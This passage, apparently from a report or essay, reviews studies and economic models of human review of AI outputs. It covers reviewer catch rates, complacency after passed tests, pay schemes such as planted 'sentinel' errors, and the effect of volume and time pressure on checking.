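| Bad commands per 1,000 | Bad commands rejected | Acceptable commands rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate (q) |
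|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 97% | 10% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 15% |

If ordinary users caught 13.6% of bad commands, as the testers did, and rejected nothing else, about 22% of all commands would have to be bad to produce a 3% rejection rate. That would be very high for a product that so many people use for work. More probably, most rejected commands are harmless but unwanted, or users catch a larger share of bad commands on their own projects than the testers did.

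We can't estimate q from the 39% rejection rate for plans either, because a user who rejects four plans in ten over matters of taste may still approve the one that would delete customer records. Estimating q requires cases where the correct answer is known, and one way to get them is to plant errors, as Anthropic did.

### Passing tests and other surface signs

Reviewers who have lost the habit of close checking may still look for a sign that the output is sound, such as a passed test, a tidy layout or a plausible total, and accept the output when they find one.

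After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the automated checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

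Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the mistake, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 of those, the extra work was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Participants tested something specific to the requirements in 40 tasks, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They misread that evidence five times, and four other times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. About two thirds of the missed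 defects were in tasks where the participant never tested a specific requirement. One participant who had run the available tests explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

A manager watching the participants might have misjudged who was working well. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent 62% of the time not typing on the tasks where they succeeded, compared with 43% on the others, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Software that measures diligence by counting clicks and keystrokes would miss much of the useful work.

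Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

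A much larger experiment found a similar pattern in the kinds of error people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to review figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, both of which they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. This lower rate partly reflects a lack of expertise, so even a fully attentive reviewer might have missed these errors.

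### Confidence after a missed error

In the programming experiment, participants mostly felt confident even when they had not checked enough, so an employer would have learned very little by asking how confident they were. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix (79%). In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 on tasks where they failed to fix the defect and 4.30 on tasks where they fixed it.

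Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on the same five-point scale, for the task in which they fixed the defect. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing different people, since people use the scale differently. Participants also had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, whereas a claims handler whose manager reads the ratings has a reason to report a thorough check every time.

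A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task that had failed the automated checks, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 cases (9%). A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust.

The 9% figure comes from only six people, and different tasks appeared in the two positions. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The size of the fall also suggests that chance played a part. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if a correct task merely returned people to their ordinary level of trust, their success rate should have gone back to about that level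 rather than fallen to 9%.

The evidence for improvement between rounds comes from more people. After the first round, participants learned how their three solutions had performed, and their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second), but their checks were more often aimed at a specific requirement, and they were better at recognising a defect once they had produced evidence of it. Practice may explain some of this. Some participants may also have started to suspect a trick; one thought there "might be a trap in the questions". Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

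### Short runs of success and the effort of disagreeing

In a direct test, Beck and colleagues did not find that a few correct outputs at the start of a job made reviewers less careful, though this would be expected if one correct task can restore trust. Each participant reviewed ten figures. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, and the two groups performed about equally well on the remaining seven.

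This is good evidence against the idea that reviewers form a lasting opinion of an AI system within minutes. It is weaker evidence about complacency after months of accurate work. Every participant received four wrong suggestions among the last seven, so even those whose first three were correct were reviewing a system that was wrong on 40% of the ten figures. Reviewing the figures also took only about ten minutes, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues saw complacency in their simulator after about 20.

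Participants' existing opinions of AI mattered more. People with a favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics, who were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the result. Still, an organisation that asks its keenest AI users to review the AI's work may be choosing the people least likely to catch its mistakes.

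Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. In most offices, too, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. A claims handler can accept a recommendation with one click but may have to write a paragraph to overturn it.

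Yet the group with the extra work was slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. Having to find the right figure had also discouraged people from rejecting correct ones, and this gain outweighed the errors they missed. In a fuller statistical analysis, the difference in accuracy disappeared. Making it harder to disagree therefore lowered both q and r, the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, and did no measurable net harm. On a claims desk where the AI is wrong far less often than in this experiment, lowering r would matter more, and requiring a written reason for overturning a decision might even help. The balance could easily tip the other way if missed errors cost much more than mistaken corrections. (The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, with no clear effect.)

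### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the prediction that better AI leads to less careful review, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job solely on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's score on a mathematics test and could check every decision against it.

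The recruiters worked either without an AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and could test it on eight practice applications with feedback. The main results cover the next 32 applications.

Recruiters with the 75% AI followed its advice about 53% of the time, and those with the 85% AI about 74% of the time. Recruiters spent an average of 20 seconds on each application without AI, about the same with the 85% AI, and about 10 seconds more with the 75% AI. The better AI reduced effort only compared with the worse one, so "falling asleep" is a strong description. The result could equally mean that the less accurate AI made recruiters work harder. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

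Dell'Acqua's best-known finding is that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions. They were right about whether to interview or reject a candidate about one percentage point more often, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.5). The difference was larger, and on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06), on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for being confident when right. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent summary from Dell'Acqua's own institution, calls the results "clear and striking", but the figures for interview decisions don't support that description.

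Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a very different lesson from the same numbers, arguing that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. Recruiters made the correct decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, so recruiters' interventions lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Recruiters with the worse AI were barely more accurate than that AI would have been alone.

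The rate at which recruiters followed the 85% accurate AI shows roughly how they lost so much accuracy. They departed from its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications. To end up at 74.4% accuracy, they must have corrected about eight of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Catching about half of the errors is respectable, but the AI made so many correct recommendations that recruiters lost more accuracy by overturning some of them than they gained by correcting errors. These figures are rough, and the same calculation for the worse AI would mean that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe.

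Results from the group with the nearly perfect AI support Collins even more strongly. These recruiters knew that the AI's recommendations had been right more than 99% of the time, yet they overruled about 15% of them and made the correct decision only about 85% of the time. The experiment is often cited as a warning about over-reliance, but it also contains a lot of under-reliance. Recruiters working without AI were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications, which undermines the assumption in Dell'Acqua's model that effort guarantees a correct answer.

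Collins doubts that recruiters' accuracy would differ between the two imperfect AIs if the experiment were repeated, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions to recruiters said the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the worse one performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected how closely people checked. If the wording was responsible, an employer might be able to keep reviewers alert by describing a good system more cautiously instead of installing a worse one.

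Collins's argument is strongest where an employer has measured the AI's accuracy on the exact outcome it cares about, as Dell'Acqua could with mathematics scores. The recruiters also could not interview a candidate or call a former employer before deciding. A claims handler who doubts a refusal, however, can phone the claimant and may learn something that was not in the file or available to the AI.

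## What it costs to keep people checking

An employer whose reviewers have stopped looking closely can try paying them for good results, but the AI produces most of those results even if nobody checks. If a claims handler earns a bonus for every correct decision and the system is right 99.9% of the time, the handler can collect almost all the bonuses by accepting every decision the system makes.

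According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of research by its business operations scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, even where a person and an AI together would serve the firm best. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Their argument covers only motivation, but attention also fades in people who have no financial reason to save effort.

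### Paying for correct decisions

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives the problem from a model of a reviewer who weighs pay against effort. The employer can't see how hard the reviewer works, only whether the final output is right. Effort, e, runs from 0, where the reviewer submits the AI's output unread, to 1, where the reviewer catches every error. In the simplest version, the catch rate equals effort (q = e). The burden of effort on the reviewer is e²/2, so each further bit of effort is more tiring than the last.

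If an insurer pays a reward R for each correct decision, the handler's average pay per claim, minus the cost of effort, is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

A little more effort adds to pay at the rate pR and to the cost of effort at the rate e. The handler stops where the two are equal:

e = pR.

The table gives the reward that would persuade a handler to catch half of the errors (e = 0.5).

| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct decision | Average pay per claim |
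|---|---|---|
| 10% | €5 | €4.75 |
| 1% | €50 | €49.75 |
| 0.1% | €500 | €499.75 |

This effort costs the handler the equivalent of 12.5 cents in every row. The reward rises a hundredfold because the handler's effort changes the outcome of fewer and fewer claims, while the insurer still pays it on nearly all of them. A wrong decision on a house-fire claim might cost €50,000. With p at 0.1%, a handler who catches half of the errors would then prevent an average loss of €25 per claim. That would justify the €5 check from the earlier example but not a €500 reward.

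Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules of this kind don't solve the problem. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer cares only about average pay, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any other rule that rewards accuracy and never pays less than zero, the value of the pay to the reviewer must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower but still has no upper limit. The proof covers bonuses for a high overall score, payment for agreeing with other reviewers, and random spot checks. Spot checks do little because a randomly chosen claim is nearly always correct, whether or not the reviewer read it.

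The proof holds fixed the number of decisions that the employer judges together, but a firm could increase that number as its AI improves. In the same model, with p at 0.1%, a prize of about €824 for 1,000 correct decisions in a row would also produce an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of only 50 cents per claim. But about 39% of the handlers who did exactly what the insurer wanted would win nothing, and anyone who knew they had already missed an error would have no reason to keep checking. The insurer would also have to establish the right answer to all 1,000 claims.

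### Paying for planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is the sentinel task, a task with a known, deliberately planted AI error. The employer plants errors in a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects one. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, effort becomes

e = ρb.

The AI's error rate no longer affects the handler's effort or the cost of the bonus. If ρ is 5% and b is €10, effort is again 0.5. The handler catches half of the planted errors, so the bonus costs an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × €10, or 25 cents per claim, whether the AI is wrong on 10% of claims or 0.1%.

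On the house-fire claims, this would add about 50 cents to the €5 cost of each check, with 25 cents going to bonuses and about the same to the time handlers spend on planted files. Preparing those files would cost extra. The insurer also has to decide whether the check is worth its cost. At an error rate of 0.01%, the same check would prevent an average loss of only €2.50 per claim, which is less than the €5 it costs before any bonus.

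Much of the saving comes from paying only when the AI was wrong. With p at 0.1%, the insurer could plant no errors and pay €500 for each genuine error that a handler corrects. In the model, effort would again be 0.5. The insurer would pay on only one claim in 2,000, so the average cost would again be 25 cents per claim. The impossibility proof doesn't rule out this bounty, because the bounty depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on the final answer. But a handler who reviews 40 files a day would earn it only about once every ten weeks. Planted errors allow smaller, more frequent rewards and let the employer measure the catch rate.

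The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell which cases contain planted errors before checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes or altering its correct outputs, which is easier to do in bulk but may leave clues. A partial ability to spot planted errors does limited damage. If handlers think an ordinary claim has a 4% chance of containing one instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can recognise every planted error without checking, they have no reason to check genuine claims, but they will still score very well on the planted ones.

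Reviewers must also know the rules and respond to them rationally. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers, whose effort followed the formula. Combined with a method for choosing which items people label, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on opinion-survey data and 70% on protein data. It still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the employer expected. These are estimates of what an employer would gain if real people behaved roughly as the model assumes.

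The model also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, and this gap matters more as the AI improves. A bonus for catching planted errors gives reviewers no reason to avoid spoiling correct outputs, so a handler in doubt would do well to overturn the decision. If p is 0.1% and reviewers catch half of the errors, wrongly overturning one correct decision in 2,000 would cancel the benefit of review. An insurer would probably need to include files it knows to be correct and deduct something when a handler overturns them.

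### Human authority and less reliable AI

Wharton lists three options for a firm that won't pay to keep people attentive: rely on the AI and accept occasional failures, limit or delay its use, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Accepting failures makes sense when the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate.

Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, and the formula shows why. If the AI is wrong on 0.1% of claims but all its errors fall in an identifiable 2% of claims, the error rate within that group is 5%. The reward needed for an effort of 0.5 then falls from €500 to €10, and the insurer pays it on only one claim in 50.

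Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, earlier studied who should have the final say, given that people work harder when the decision is theirs. Their model can describe a company that uses both a hiring manager and an AI to look for good candidates. The AI identifies them with probability E, and the manager with a probability equal to the manager's effort. The company and the manager want slightly different things. The company gets a share α of its full benefit if the manager's favourite is hired, and the manager gets a share β of their full benefit if the company's favourite is hired.

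A manager who makes the decision uses the AI's choice only after finding nothing. If the AI decides instead, the manager's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. If the manager's full benefit is 1 and effort e subtracts e²/2 from the manager's payoff, the manager's effort is 1 − Eβ in the first case and 1 − E in the second. A better AI reduces that effort in both cases, but more when the AI decides. The table shows the results for α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, with the company's full benefit set to 1.

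| Arrangement | Effort (E = 60%) | Company's benefit (E = 60%) | Effort (E = 95%) | Company's benefit (E = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Manager decides, with AI | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| AI decides | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The company should let the stronger AI decide. With the weaker one, it should leave the decision to the manager, though having no AI would be better still. The case for having no AI assumes that a manager without AI puts in full effort and always identifies the good candidates, which few real managers could do. Dell'Acqua's model makes a similar assumption.

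Athey and colleagues also describe cases in which the company would deliberately limit the AI's quality. An "unreliable AI" has the final say but fails often enough that people keep working. An "antagonistic AI" leaves the decision to people but recommends things they dislike, so they work to find an alternative. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI might provoke them into reading every application, but only to argue for the candidates they already favoured.

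Making a very accurate AI worse is hard to justify. If an insurer replaced a system that is wrong on 0.1% of claims with one that is wrong on 5%, its claims handlers would have to catch 98% of the errors just to match what the better system achieves with no review. The approach also has little experimental support, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not make clearly better interview decisions with the worse AI. Sentinel tasks could keep people alert without adding real errors, if the employer intercepts any planted errors that reviewers miss. But they could still make people distrust the system, as Bainbridge warned about artificial failures.

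### Duty, reputation and liability

The pay model leaves out much of what motivates professionals. A doctor who misses an AI system's error may face a lawsuit, and a handler may lose their job. Yin and colleagues exclude penalties by assuming that pay can't fall below zero, and the paradox depends heavily on that assumption.

If the insurer in the model fined handlers €500 for each error they let through, they would exert an effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1%. They would pay the fine on only one claim in 2,000, an average of 25 cents per claim, which the insurer could add to their wages. This would make the fine far cheaper for the insurer than the €500 reward, which was ruinous.

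Employers usually can't fine staff that heavily, and economists call this protection limited liability. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) builds on it, assuming that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, which widens the gap in effort between the two. If careless work turns out fine half the time, each extra euro of that gap adds two euros to the wage needed to make carefulness worthwhile. Firms may respond by replacing careful, well-paid jobs with careless, badly paid ones, even when the careful jobs would create more total value. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a related effect in investment work, where better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more.

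The threat of dismissal can act like a large fine. Suppose the insurer traces one missed error in ten and dismisses the handler responsible, who loses a job worth €20,000 more than their next best option. The average penalty for missing an error is then €2,000, which is more than enough to produce full effort at an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.01%, however, effort falls to 0.2. Any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small as the AI improves, so liability and reputation only postpone the problem.

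Liability also works poorly when workers bear only part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so if that rate falls tenfold, a worker must be ten times better at spotting errors for checking to remain worthwhile. A small improvement in the AI can also make a worker who is poor at spotting errors switch straight from doing the whole task to delegating it without checking. That choice can be rational for the worker but bad for the institution, which loses more from a failure.

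A severe penalty doesn't necessarily make people more independent, either. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rational person will accept advice from an AI less accurate than they are if working alone takes effort. The most accuracy they will give up equals the cost of the effort divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. With effort valued at one cent, a six-cent reward and no penalty, the person will defer to an AI up to 17 percentage points less accurate. A €1 penalty reduces this to about one point. But if the AI is more accurate than the person and they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, a larger penalty gives them even more reason to follow it.

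Professional duty is different because a lower error rate need not weaken it. Someone who takes pride in reading every file gets the same satisfaction whether or not the file contains an error. Wharton's summary states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers no data to support this. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with a nearly perfect AI sometimes overruled it, although they would have earned more by following it. This is some evidence that people keep using their own judgement without a financial reason.

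### Experiments on payment

Several experiments have found that money makes people rely on AI more selectively. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer and an AI assistant that was wrong about half the time. Some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the assistant, pay and feedback raised the rejection rate for its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had not just become more sceptical. Shaw and Nave did not test the feedback separately from the money, so feedback may explain much of the effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also found less over-reliance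 with a higher bonus, in an experiment with 114 people.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of penalising wrong answers. Participants answered six questions about obscure visual details in films, with advice available from an AI that was nearly always wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and could decline to answer without losing money. In the experiment that reminded these participants of the stakes before every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI got about 28% right. The stakes were tiny and participants had no way to learn how bad the advice was, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of professional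 liability.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, offering raters a bonus for accuracy neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced over-reliance. Raters working without AI help were more accurate with the bonus on the cases that the model got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), though this difference was only just statistically significant.

Employers could also reward people for working independently of the AI. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes, with an AI's suggestion and confidence level beside each one. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves and the AI was not confident.

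| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed people's reliance on the AI far more than their accuracy. The accuracy gaps of one percentage point between groups of 60 would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance, although Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant after weighting the data. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for those with no bonus.

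Some participants gamed the bonus by choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's answer. Answers that matched the AI's after a participant chose "solve" made up 45% of the total with a bonus on every image, compared with 17% without one. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but participants also said they had copied the AI for the money. A bonus for working independently could similarly pay claims handlers to retype the AI's recommendation.

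None of these experiments tests the central prediction of the contracting paradox, that the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rare, because the AI was wrong far more often than a system that an insurer would consider leaving unchecked. Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest, because it varied the AI's accuracy while offering everyone the same bonus of up to $20 on top of an hourly wage that averaged about $40. Recruiters worked faster with the better of the two imperfect AIs, which fits the theory. But recruiters with no AI were about as quick, even though their bonus depended entirely on their own work. The theory doesn't explain this, so the financial return on effort can't be the only thing that determined how hard they worked.

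## How volume and time pressure change review

Pay can motivate reviewers to try harder, but it doesn't give them more time. A claims handler who works 420 minutes a day and receives 400 AI decisions has about one minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the handler can check 42 of them, about a tenth.

That share can shrink without any change in policy. When the insurer's system produced 42 decisions a day, one handler could check them all. At 100 decisions a day, the handler can check 42% of them, and at 4,000, about 1%. The procedure may still require a handler to approve every decision, and the handler may click "approve" 4,000 times, but nearly all of those decisions are approved without a real check.

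The catch rate falls too. A handler who finds 60% of the errors in the files they check properly will find only 6.3% of all errors if they check 42 random files out of 400. Spending one minute on every file would do better if it caught more than 6.3% of the errors. A one-minute check would probably catch more than that share of swapped digits or missing signatures, but not of refusals that contradict a plumber's report on page nine. The best use of the day depends on which errors do the most damage, and on whether the insurer can pick out the risky files in advance.

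Checking all 400 decisions properly would take almost ten handlers. If the AI is wrong on 0.5% of claims, the break-even rule just about justifies hiring them, because each €5 check prevents €6 of losses on average. But the insurer can increase the AI's output in an afternoon, while recruiting and training nine more handlers may take months. Until then, it will check fewer decisions than the break-even rule justifies.

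### Verification as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this argument to the whole economy. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating tasks, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the results can fall. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and verification becomes the scarce input. Catalini and colleagues suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge the output in seconds.

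They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may still profit from using AI for such work without checks if it bears only part of the losses, like the insurer that wrongly refuses claims. They also warn against using AI to do the checking, because it may have the same blind spots as the systems it checks.

This argument is theoretical, and the time needed for verification is less fixed than it implies. If the insurer's system displayed the relevant policy clause and invoice beside each decision, a check might take three minutes instead of ten, and one handler could check 140 files a day. But easier checks still take time. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI system's answers to evidence in research papers. Participants had about 20 minutes, and over half said that lack of time kept them from using the interface fully.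 One "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

Catalini and colleagues also argue that verification capacity caps the value people can get from AI, which is too strong where the error rate is low and an organisation can measure it. The insurer could still test whether its error rate is below the break-even point by auditing about 720 random claims, even if it decided ten million claims a year instead of 10,000. At ten minutes per claim, the audit would take one handler about 17 days, though thorough checks would take longer. The audit wouldn't help wrongly refused claimants outside the sample. Their argument is more convincing for work whose errors emerge years later, because auditors don't yet have correct answers to compare with the AI's.

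### Experiments with deadlines

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied how people use AI advice when time is short. Participants solved puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

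In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock, while others saw two countdowns, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The accuracy scores in the table give half a mark for choosing an inferior medicine. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted.

| | Seconds per puzzle (no clock / clock) | Accuracy (no clock / clock) | Over-reliance (no clock / clock) |
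|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 / 44 | 0.66 / 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown first | 76 / 41 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 / 55 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.44 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before answering took a quarter less time than those who had to answer first, and were about as accurate. They also accepted far more of the AI's imperfect recommendations than people who saw the advice first without time pressure. Accuracy fell by only three points because most of the advice was right and some of the imperfect advice earned half marks. Average accuracy would be a much poorer guide to the harm on a claims desk where errors are rare but expensive.

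Time pressure lowered scores most among people without AI. Hurried participants who saw the AI's advice first scored 0.74, more than the AI would have scored alone (0.70) and far more than hurried participants without it. In an exploratory analysis of people given a mixture of formats under time pressure, those who tended to over-rely on the AI did better on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing its advice (70%, compared with 55%). Answering first mainly slowed the others down.

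The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance did not rise significantly, perhaps because people who had worked with a clock kept working fast after it disappeared. Practice may explain some of that speed. But if hurrying becomes a habit, claims staff who rush through the week after a storm may keep rushing once the queue has cleared.

People may also hurry more than a deadline requires. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. For some reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They averaged about 20 seconds on these reviews, compared with 30 without a deadline, and were slightly less accurate. One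 participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

In Haduong and Smith's study, the deadline seems to have made participants who saw explanations of the AI's advice worse at telling good advice from bad. It made them less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and also less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Haduong and Smith conclude that the deadline made people rely more on the AI, but people who simply deferred more would have switched more often in both cases.

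Time pressure may only modestly increase experts' reliance on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it.

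Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong AI advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

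The AI reduced the experts' error by more than the countdown increased it. Their average error was 13.6 points when they worked alone without a countdown and 12.2 points with both the AI and a countdown. They had already seen the images once before using the AI, which may have helped a little.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, found a similar benefit in emergency medicine. They gave 35 trauma providers a limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. When a simulated AI summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment, providers made correct decisions more often than when they had no AI, and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary without a recommendation produced no significant improvement.

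*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust", and uses that effect to validate a new measure of reliance. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation in time-critical situations. Part of the disagreement may come from whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start, and more time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In another, by Cao and colleagues, people answered first, and more time made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, hurried people stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. A rushed handler may therefore over-rely on a recommendation that appears with the file, and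 under-rely on one that arrives after they have decided.

### Raising the stakes

Haduong and Smith expected people to review more carefully when mistakes cost more. For some of the hotel reviews, they deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. Participants spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The penalty did help one group, the participants who saw the text with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. It led them to accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. But the highlighting had made people less willing to accept correct advice, and even with the penalty they were no more willing than people who saw no highlighting. This is weak evidence that pressure improves AI-assisted decisions.

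In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that higher stakes could make reliance worse. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of creatures built from blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and would lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other read that it was life-threatening and would lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

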